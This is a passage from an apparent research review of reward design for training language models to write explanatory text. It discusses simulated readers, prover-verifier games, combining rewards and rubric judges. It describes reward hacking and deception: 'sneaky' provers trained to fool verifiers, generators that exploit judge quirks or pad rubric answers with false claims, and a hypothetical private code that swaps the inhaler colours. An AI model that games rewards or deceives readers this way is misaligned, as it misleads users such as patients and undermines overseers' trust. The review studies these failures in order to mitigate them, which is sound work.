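Even with the test questions, the judge's estimates of expected knowledge gain did no better than a count of shared words. None of the correlations differs significantly from zero. The intervals are wide because there are only 40 articles, so a moderate relationship remains possible for most of these scores. The interval for the clarity score runs from −0.22 to 0.39, which makes a strong relationship unlikely.

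The simulated reader did not clearly do better at this level. It correctly predicted which generator people would learn more from on average, but its learning gains on individual topics correlated only weakly with people's. Predicting the average may be enough to compare two finished generators, but GRPO depends on small differences between texts on the same topic.

In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate suspense or humour from 0 to 100, and used its ratings to choose among six drafts of each part of a story. When they compared the model's ratings with those of ten people, a difference of less than ten points did not reliably show which passage people would rate higher. Suspense and humour are different from understanding, but a reward from a simulated reader would need the same kind of check.

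### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Developers can use a less capable reader instead of asking a capable model to act ignorant. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using solutions to primary-school arithmetic problems. They wanted solutions to be *legible*, meaning that a reader can tell whether they are correct. Legibility is narrower than understanding, because a reader can check a solution without learning how to solve the next problem, but checking does require following the text.

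Researchers first trained a model only to reach the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions became "largely unintelligible" even when the answer was right. The researchers then gave human contractors solutions from different stages of training and 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions written before this training. With later solutions they were slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

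The remedy was a game between two models. The smaller model, the *verifier*, learns to predict whether a solution is correct, and can be trained with a thousandth of the larger model's compute. The larger model, the *prover*, writes solutions and is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, a fresh verifier trains on examples that include the latest deceptions, and the prover starts again against this tougher verifier. The game includes the sneaky role because a verifier that had seen only unintentional mistakes might accept anything that looked orderly.

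The reward depends first on how convincing a solution is. A solution that the verifier scores at or below the average for its batch gets −1, whatever its answer. Above the average, the reward equals the distance from the average, positive if the solution suits the role and negative if it does not. In the helpful role, a wrong solution 0.8 above average therefore gets −0.8, which is better than the −1 for a correct but unconvincing one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, but training went worse.

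Over successive rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and the contractors judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often. The main study used 75 contractors and nearly 16,000 judgements, and the team excluded four contractors for performing at chance. These results are good evidence that text written for a weak model can become easier for people to check.

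By contrast, contractors found mistakes in the sneaky solutions harder to spot in later rounds. This was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result. If the finding holds, the same training makes a model better at both explaining clearly and deceiving readers, and the prompt determines which it does.

The verifier's size affected the results. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training was unstable, and the prover filled a solution about the age of a girl's father with talk of "useful concepts". When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The team suspects that a very weak verifier can't check anything and that one as large as the prover is too easy for the prover to imitate and fool, but it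 couldn't rule out that badly chosen settings caused these results.

These results differ from those of Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators got worse after training. Their reward models had to judge arguments without seeing the story, whereas this verifier learned from problems with known answers and from deliberate attempts to deceive it. The game therefore requires known answers, which are available for arithmetic but not for most explanatory writing.

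### The price of legibility, and a translator

Training for legibility lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of OpenAI's helpful prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. A *solver* is trained only to get the right answer. A separate *translator* then rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer.

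The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game with the same kind of model reached only 22.3%. This gap may overstate the translator's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused much of its loss of accuracy.

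The paper reports no tests of the translations on people, only that the text became shorter and more structured. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. With the paper's settings, a translation of a wrong answer loses at most about 1.7 points if it convinces the verifier more than average, and 2 points if it is less convincing. The penalty therefore favors making wrong answers look at least slightly more convincing than average, and only a test with people could show whether readers would be misled.

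A translator is attractive for explanatory writing because one model could work out what a patient needs to know and another could put it into words the patient understands. But the translator's reward would need to detect every fact lost in translation, which is much harder than checking whether two numbers match.

### Readers who already know the answer

If a reader already knows the answer to a question, that question can't measure how well a text explains it. Developers working with human readers can find such questions in advance and replace them. Simulated readers pose a problem because the model's knowledge far exceeds that of the people it simulates. Even with every component in place, the simulated students in KnowledgeGain had more knowledge before reading than the real students did.

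Suppose the model simulating the patient can answer, without reading the leaflet, that a preventive inhaler takes days to work. A leaflet that explains this then earns the same reward as one that omits it, so the reward does not encourage the generator to include it. The leaflets would come to omit the facts that a language model can supply but a patient doesn't know. The patient-education study dropped questions that its model could answer after reading an irrelevant text. This avoids crediting a text for answers the model could give without it, but it also leaves the text untested on those facts.

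Dropping questions also doesn't remove the model's knowledge of medical vocabulary, which the reader in the patient-education study had too. A memory trace limits what the model remembers from the leaflet, but not what it could understand while reading.

### Writing for the known questions

A generator with access to the questions can earn full marks by printing only the answers. "Brown: mornings and evenings. Blue: attacks." would answer two questions about inhalers but leave the patient unprepared for anything else. Hiding the questions helps less than it seems to, because reinforcement learning can still train the generator to cover the usual question topics. Soós and colleagues warn that optimising for their metric could favour answerable facts over nuance, uncertainty and scientific caution.

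Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, measured a similar effect in programs that shorten text. They took 300 paragraphs, each with several questions, and gave the program only one question per paragraph. A language model estimated which sentences were needed to answer that question, and the program kept about a quarter of the text. The same model then answered all the questions from what was left.

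For one paragraph about Pushkin, the known question was whether he was a published and recognised author. The program kept the two sentences about his early success but cut the sentence about his transfer from the capital, which was needed to answer a hidden question about what happened to him in 1820.

On average, selecting sentences for the known question raised accuracy on it by 11.4 percentage points compared with deleting sentences at random. On the hidden questions, the average difference was −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.6. Accuracy was 4.3 points higher on hidden questions that relied on some of the same sentences as the known one, but 2.9 points lower on the others.

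The pattern did not hold everywhere. On reports of clinical trials, selecting for one claim also helped with others, because it happened to keep more of the evidence for them. On a collection of factual claims, hidden claims seemed to gain 17.2 points, but Yao and colleagues detected no gain in a stricter test that scored answers by what the remaining text supported.

Their program only deleted sentences, and models did all the reading, so the experiment is only an analogy for a trained writer, which could reshape every sentence around the known questions. The experiment does suggest an easy safeguard, which is to write two sets of questions from each source, use one for the reward and keep the other hidden. If scores rise on the first set and stay flat on the second, the generator has learned to write for the rewarded questions only. KnowledgeGain's human study used new topics, but its questions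 came from the same procedure as those behind the filter, so it can't show whether readers were better prepared for other kinds of questions.

### A private code

The last danger is *language drift*, in which a writer and an artificial reader that train together gradually give words new meanings. This can happen because their reward doesn't favour English over a code that works equally well. Suppose both earn reward when the reader picks the right inhaler. The writer could start calling the brown preventive inhaler "blue" and the blue one "brown". If the reader learned the same swap, it would always pick correctly and both would earn full reward, but a patient reading the writer's leaflet would pick up the wrong inhaler.

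Developers can keep the writer and reader from adapting to each other by freezing the reader. Laban and colleagues froze theirs in the Summary Loop because models that all kept learning might "coordinate and cheat". But the writer can still adapt to a frozen reader's weaknesses. One generator, for example, learned to output "Thought process:" because its judge accepted that as a solution. A KL penalty and a fluency score also keep the writer closer to ordinary language, though the text would be just as fluent if the writer swapped "brown" and "blue".

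In the verifier game, where both models keep learning, a very small model could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly by the end of the first round, apparently from surface features. Most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones were not, so a verifier could score well by recognising the style without checking the arithmetic. Kirchner and colleagues think this stops the verifier from improving. In later rounds the two styles became hard to tell apart. Under the reward that put correctness first, however, they stayed easy to separate, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

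Developers can check for a code by giving the texts to a model from another family that took no part in the training. They can also have that model paraphrase each text before the usual reader sees it, which should remove a signal hidden in the style but preserve an explanation. Paraphrasing would not remove the code in the swapped inhalers example, but that code would fail with the new reader, which would take "blue" to mean blue.

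## How are rewards combined so that polish cannot make up for missing meaning?

A developer who wants texts to be both informative and well written usually scores each quality separately, then combines the scores into the single number that training tries to increase. The method of combining them can determine which text gets the higher reward. Suppose text A, like the clumsy warning on the shed door, scores 0.9 for meaning and 0.4 for polish, while text B, like the platitude about a shared journey, scores 0.1 for meaning and 1.0 for polish.

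| Rule | Text A | Text B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: 0.4 × meaning + 0.6 × polish | 0.60 | 0.64 | B |
| Product: meaning × polish | 0.36 | 0.10 | A |
| The same sum, but 0 if meaning is below 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | A |

Any weight on meaning above 0.43 would reverse the first row, but other pairs of texts would then have the same problem. An extra 0.1 of polish adds 0.06 to the reward, however little the text conveys. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, describes a reward that added points for correct answers and grounding, and subtracted points for cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. This reward produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone, but the model could still earn the other points with a wrong answer.

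With the product, adding 0.1 of polish raises text A's score by 0.09 and text B's by only 0.01, so a generator gains little by polishing an empty text. Polish can still make up for some missing meaning, though. A text with 0.4 for meaning and 1.0 for polish scores 0.40, which is higher than text A's score. The threshold also lets polish make up for missing meaning above its cut-off, where a text with 0.5 for meaning and 1.0 for polish scores 0.80. When every text in a group falls below the cut-off, they all get 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A threshold can also be too low. For example, a vague answer could pass the flag for trivial answers in the patient-education reward.

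A developer can also misjudge the effect of the weights in a sum. If the texts in a GRPO group differ greatly in polish and only slightly in meaning, polish has the larger effect on the update even when both have the same weight. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) corrects for this by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its score, then doubling the weight for topic coverage. *LongWriter-Zero* computes separate advantages for length, writing quality and format, and averages the three. This stops one score from dominating because of its scale, but the result is still a sum. If texts A and B were the only two in a group, each would have an advantage of +1 on one score and −1 on the other, so both would average 0.

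Countable features such as length are safer as limits on a reward than as goals. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for transcribing documents that multiplies several of its accuracy scores by three factors. One falls to zero as the output becomes far too long, another falls to 0.3 as it becomes far too short, and the third is the share of the output that isn't runaway repetition. These factors can only lower the reward, so a model can't earn any just by getting the length right. ODIN, by contrast, tries to remove length from the quality score.

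All of these rules assume that the meaning score measures meaning. Suppose the generator finds a phrase that raises the judge's meaning score for text B from 0.1 to 0.9. Text B then passes the threshold, its sum rises from 0.64 to 0.96, and its product rises from 0.10 to 0.90. The gain is two and a half times as large under the product as under the sum, because the product depends more on the meaning score. Testing a simulated reader with questions, as Soós and colleagues did to filter training articles, is probably harder to game than a single rating, but a generator can learn to write for those questions too.

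### A Catalan simplifier that ran on

Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion, in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, built a reward for training IberianLLM, a seven-billion-parameter model, to simplify single sentences. The reward combines its terms by both subtraction and multiplication. It is based on SARI because no score for Catalan existed that works without human-written references.

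As *SiTSE* (2024) explains, SARI compares an output with both the original sentence and the reference, and averages three scores:

- ADD covers words that the output introduces. It combines the share of them that also occur in the reference (precision) with the share of the reference's new words that the output found (recall).
- KEEP does the same for words retained from the original.
- DELETE is the share of the removed words that the reference also leaves out.

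The full metric also counts sequences of up to four words, but single words are enough to show the weakness. In an invented example, the original is "The physician commenced treatment promptly", and the reference is "The doctor started treatment quickly".

| Output | ADD | KEEP | DELETE | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The physician started treatment." | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 77 |
| "The physician started treatment. The doctor was quick and started quickly." | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 82 |

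The first output introduces one of the reference's three new words. The second output, another attempt, introduces all three, and this gain outweighs the loss for "was", "quick" and "and".

IberianLLM often failed to produce the token that ends an output and kept writing until it reached the maximum length. These run-on outputs often had higher SARI scores than the same outputs cut short. The extra text could lower SARI's DELETE component by bringing back words that should have been removed, but it also gave the model more chances to match the reference. Training on SARI alone could have taught the model to run on every time.

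The team's reward was therefore

reward = max(0, SARI/100 − copy penalty) × length penalty

The copy penalty is 0.5 if the output is identical to the original sentence and the reference is not. The length penalty is a multiplier that stays at 1 until the output is more than five words longer than the reference, and then becomes exp(−4 × extra words / reference length). For a 20-word reference, the multiplier is 1 at 25 words, 0.30 at 26 and 0.14 at 30.

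One word can thus reduce the reward by 70%. This is a good way to stop a model from running on, but it would also punish a simplifier for explaining a difficult term in six extra words. Explanations like that made Leroy's texts a third longer, and her readers learned more from them. The team prompted the model to explain any difficult words it had to use, so the reward conflicted with the prompt. The reward also has no penalty for stopping too soon, although *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) reports that cutting off the last 20% of a sentence's words earns a high SARI score. The model can avoid the copy penalty by changing a single word.

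The team trained three versions with GRPO. They trained one on ASSET, a collection of 2,000 English sentences, each with ten simplifications written by crowdworkers, and the other two on machine translations of ASSET into Catalan and Spanish. They tested all three on Catalan sentences from the translated ASSET and on 304 sentences from iDEM, a separate collection that experts simplified.

| Version of the model | Average SARI on ASSET, in Catalan | Average SARI on iDEM |
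|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.75 | 43.31 |
| Trained on English | 50.41 | 44.50 |
| Trained on Catalan | 50.42 | 42.82 |
| Trained on Spanish | 49.77 | 42.47 |

The length penalty worked, applying to almost half of the outputs at first and to between 0 and 5% by the end. The evidence that simplification improved is much weaker. The gains on ASSET may partly reflect sentences that appeared in both the training and test data with different references. On iDEM, only the version trained on English improved significantly, by 1.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 2.20). Each version was also trained only once. If the untrained model's test outputs were also too long, its SARI score was probably inflated, so the real improvement could be larger.

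No readers took part, and the team acknowledges that SARI doesn't agree well with human judgements. *A New Dataset and Empirical Study for Sentence Simplification in Chinese* (2023) found that word-based SARI correlated at 0.41 with people's ratings of simplicity, but at only 0.26 with their ratings of whether the meaning was preserved. *Semantic Structural Evaluation for Text Simplification* (2018) found low and often negative correlations when ranking systems that also restructure sentences. The multiplier keeps length from making up for a poor SARI score, but a good SARI score is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved.

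Developers can also apply a threshold after training. *Semi-Supervised Text Simplification with Back-Translation and Asymmetric Denoising Autoencoders* (2020) used SARI to choose among saved copies of its model, but ignored any copy whose BLEU score was below 20 on news or 70 on Wikipedia, because ungrammatical or irrelevant outputs can get high SARI scores. BLEU is also a word-matching score and has its own faults.

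### What a KL penalty buys

If the meaning score has errors, developers can try to keep the generator from exploiting them. Lambert says that most such training uses a KL penalty for this as of 2026, and that many alternatives have appeared in the literature and then vanished. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty on AlpacaFarm, a collection of open-ended instructions, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged how often the trained generator's answers beat reference answers.

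| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reward model, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| With KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With gradient regularization instead | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

In the 2022 experiments on over-optimisation, a KL penalty did no more than early stopping. Here the researchers stopped every run early, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 percentage points. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also found that training against an ordinary reward model went much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty can therefore help more than the 2022 result suggested, though a win rate from the model that supplied the preferences is weak evidence of what readers would understand.

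The KL penalty can also limit real learning. On school arithmetic, with a program checking the answers, Ackermann's smallest model got 52.1% right without the penalty and 44.2% with it. When a small language model checked the answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 1.9% right without the penalty and 55.5% with it. The penalty is most useful when the reward is easy to fool, as it usually is for prose.

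Gradient regularization, the method in the last row, deducts reward when a small change to the model's parameters would change the reward sharply. Ackermann and colleagues argue that tricks tend to sit on narrow peaks, where the reward depends on one odd piece of formatting. The method adds about a tenth of a second to a step that takes over seven seconds. But they warn that it may favour a wrong answer if the reward is high over a wide area. I expect platitudes to form such an area, because there are thousands of ways to write one and a judge that rewards polish would score nearly all of them highly.

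### Several judges with the same blind spot

Using more judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges rate text B's meaning at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average, 0.63, passes the threshold of 0.5, but the minimum, 0.1, fails. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) lists both rules, along with a third that penalises disagreement. Using the minimum is more cautious, but a good text can then fail because one judge misread it. If all three judges wrongly rate text B at 0.9, no rule for combining their ratings will reveal the mistake.

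Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging the scores of four judges whose errors are unrelated cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance only falls to 0.70 of a single judge's, about what 1.4 independent judges would achieve. Afrin and Shihab measured real reward models and found that four were worth about 1.5 independent ones. They also prove that no one can detect an error shared by all the judges from the judges' scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the text really were that good. Detecting it requires comparing the scores with evidence from outside the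 panel.

In Afrin and Shihab's main test with real judges, a very small generator wrote 32 answers to each arithmetic problem and the judges picked one. A panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and overrated its choices less. No more complex way of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. It's harder to know whether panels help with prose, because the two outside judges used to measure quality disagreed about it. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one tended to prefer what the other disliked.

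*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof that averaging rewards reduces reward hacking, because it brings the combined reward closer to the true one on texts the starting model would write. But training moves the generator away from those texts, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that all the members of a panel may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. That seems to have happened in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where several models judged solutions to arithmetic problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but in both cases accuracy fell late in training while the reward kept rising. Each extra judge also has to read every text, so a panel of four needs up to four times as much computation as a single judge, for perhaps one and a half times the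 protection.

### Rubrics reward what they list

A *rubric* breaks the judgement into criteria for one prompt, such as "says that the brown inhaler takes days to work". An LLM judge answers yes or no to each, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the text meets. Developers can see which qualities they are rewarding, but the reward is still a weighted sum, so meeting other criteria can make up for a false claim.

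Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions and separated two ways this goes wrong. In the first, the judge credits answers for criteria they don't meet. At each checkpoint, the researchers asked three leading models whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

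Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic, and they gave credit for claims they could infer but the text never made. The last mistake is especially bad for explanatory writing, since a patient reading it may not be able to make the same inference.

The second problem remained with the stronger judge. When the three leading models had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% for being correct or for avoiding something. The trained model had learned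 to put more into its answers, including more false claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights or adding criteria that penalise faults, but haven't tested either. Based on the arithmetic for texts A and B, a stronger option may be to multiply the rubric score by a separate correctness score. A long answer that met every criterion but got the inhalers the wrong way round would then score close to zero, if the judge noticed the error.

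*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy for generators that exploit a fixed list of criteria, and it needs no extra calls to the judge. Criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, so a generator can satisfy them everywhere with one template. At each training step, the method ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, using the same selection for every answer in a GRPO group. A template therefore raises the reward only some of the time.

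In one experiment, a model with eight billion parameters was trained on science questions, and a stronger judge from a different company checked its answers. Without dropout, which ignores half of the criteria, the score from this judge fell by 21.5 points after its peak, and late in training every answer ran to the maximum length. Dropout reduced the fall to 16.4 points, which is still large.

Rubrics don't always go wrong like this. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a system that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them, using rubrics that drew on specialists' knowledge. Its gains held up when two judges from different model families scored the answers without the rubric. However, those judges could compare each answer with a correct one, and most explanatory writing has no correct answer to compare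 with. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies failures more systematically by planting known biases in a judge, so that researchers can see when a generator begins to exploit them.

### A corrected text as the feedback

The generator can learn from a single number that "Safety is a shared journey" was bad, but not which words were at fault or what to write instead. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) use ordinary preference pairs to train the reward model to write a better version of each answer. The model learns to turn the rejected answer into the preferred one and to repeat the preferred answer unchanged.

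During reinforcement learning, the program compares the generator's answer with this corrected version. Each token before the first difference gets +1. From there on, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have written a different one, and 0 if it would have written the same one. This turns the written feedback back into numbers, with one for each token instead of one for the whole text.

GPT-4, which rated the dialogue summaries, preferred the longer one in 61% of the training pairs. Ordinary training raised the average length of a seven-billion-parameter model's summaries from 147 to 164, and they beat the original model's summaries 54% of the time. With the new rewards, the average length was 145 and the win rate was 81%. In conversations about safety, the ordinary reward led models to refuse, and their helpfulness scores collapsed. The new rewards prevented most of that loss.

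These are impressive results against padding and empty refusals, which this kind of training often produces. But GPT-4 both labelled the summaries and judged the win rates, so the 81% may partly reflect its own preferences. The method also has a drawback for explanatory writing, because a sentence that explains the inhaler correctly loses a point for each word the reward model wouldn't have used.

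### New labels

A reward model makes mistakes on texts unlike those it was trained on, so developers can collect new comparisons of the generator's latest outputs and retrain the model on them. Ackermann and colleagues mention this as one solution and note that it can be costly. In the 2022 experiments, reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. Collecting that many again, at two minutes each, would take about 67 hours of human work, although a model that already has older data might need fewer.

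The best evidence for retraining in the work described so far comes from OpenAI's game between a prover and a verifier, where each new verifier learned from the latest deceptions. The labels in that game came from known answers. With human raters, retraining should fix faults that people can see, such as repetition or a sudden increase in mentions of goblins. It won't fix a persuasive false argument, because the raters who believed it the first time will label it as good again.

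### Knowing when to stop

Stopping training early is the easiest safeguard, and may achieve much of what the others do. In Yang's medical experiment, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 without dropout, and at 31.5% with dropout that ignored half of the criteria, so a developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have gained almost nothing from dropout. The difference was somewhat larger on science, where the peaks were 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it.

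The peak is hard to find because the training judge's score keeps rising. Yang and colleagues had the stronger judge grade the model every 20 steps. They didn't train against it because it cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same generator without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the generator learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the signal's best point came within 100 steps of the best score from the three leading models.

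But the signal has the same faults as the rubric. With the stronger training judge, it kept improving until the end of training, so developers following it would have kept training. Yet when the judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers to the final ones from those runs.

### Testing people during training

A periodic test with readers would provide the outside evidence that panels and rubrics lack. Yang et al., Mahmoud et al. and Ackermann et al. all used language models for their checks, so the costs and benefits of testing with readers have to be estimated.

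If the modest 400-step training run paused every 50 steps for 200 two-minute readings, each with one question, the eight tests would take readers about 53 hours, compared with 3,400 for having people score every text. If readers answer about half of the questions correctly, the difference between two such tests has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to notice that a generator has begun to write platitudes, but not to detect a change of 3.9 points, Google's average gain from simplification. For an 80% chance of detecting a four-point change, each test would need about 2,450 readings, or 82 hours.

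The readers would have to answer questions rather than give their approval, because people in Wen's experiment approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Developers would also need new questions and new readers for a final test, because keeping the highest-scoring of eight saved versions is a small best-of-n selection on the test scores, and some of the winner's lead will be luck.
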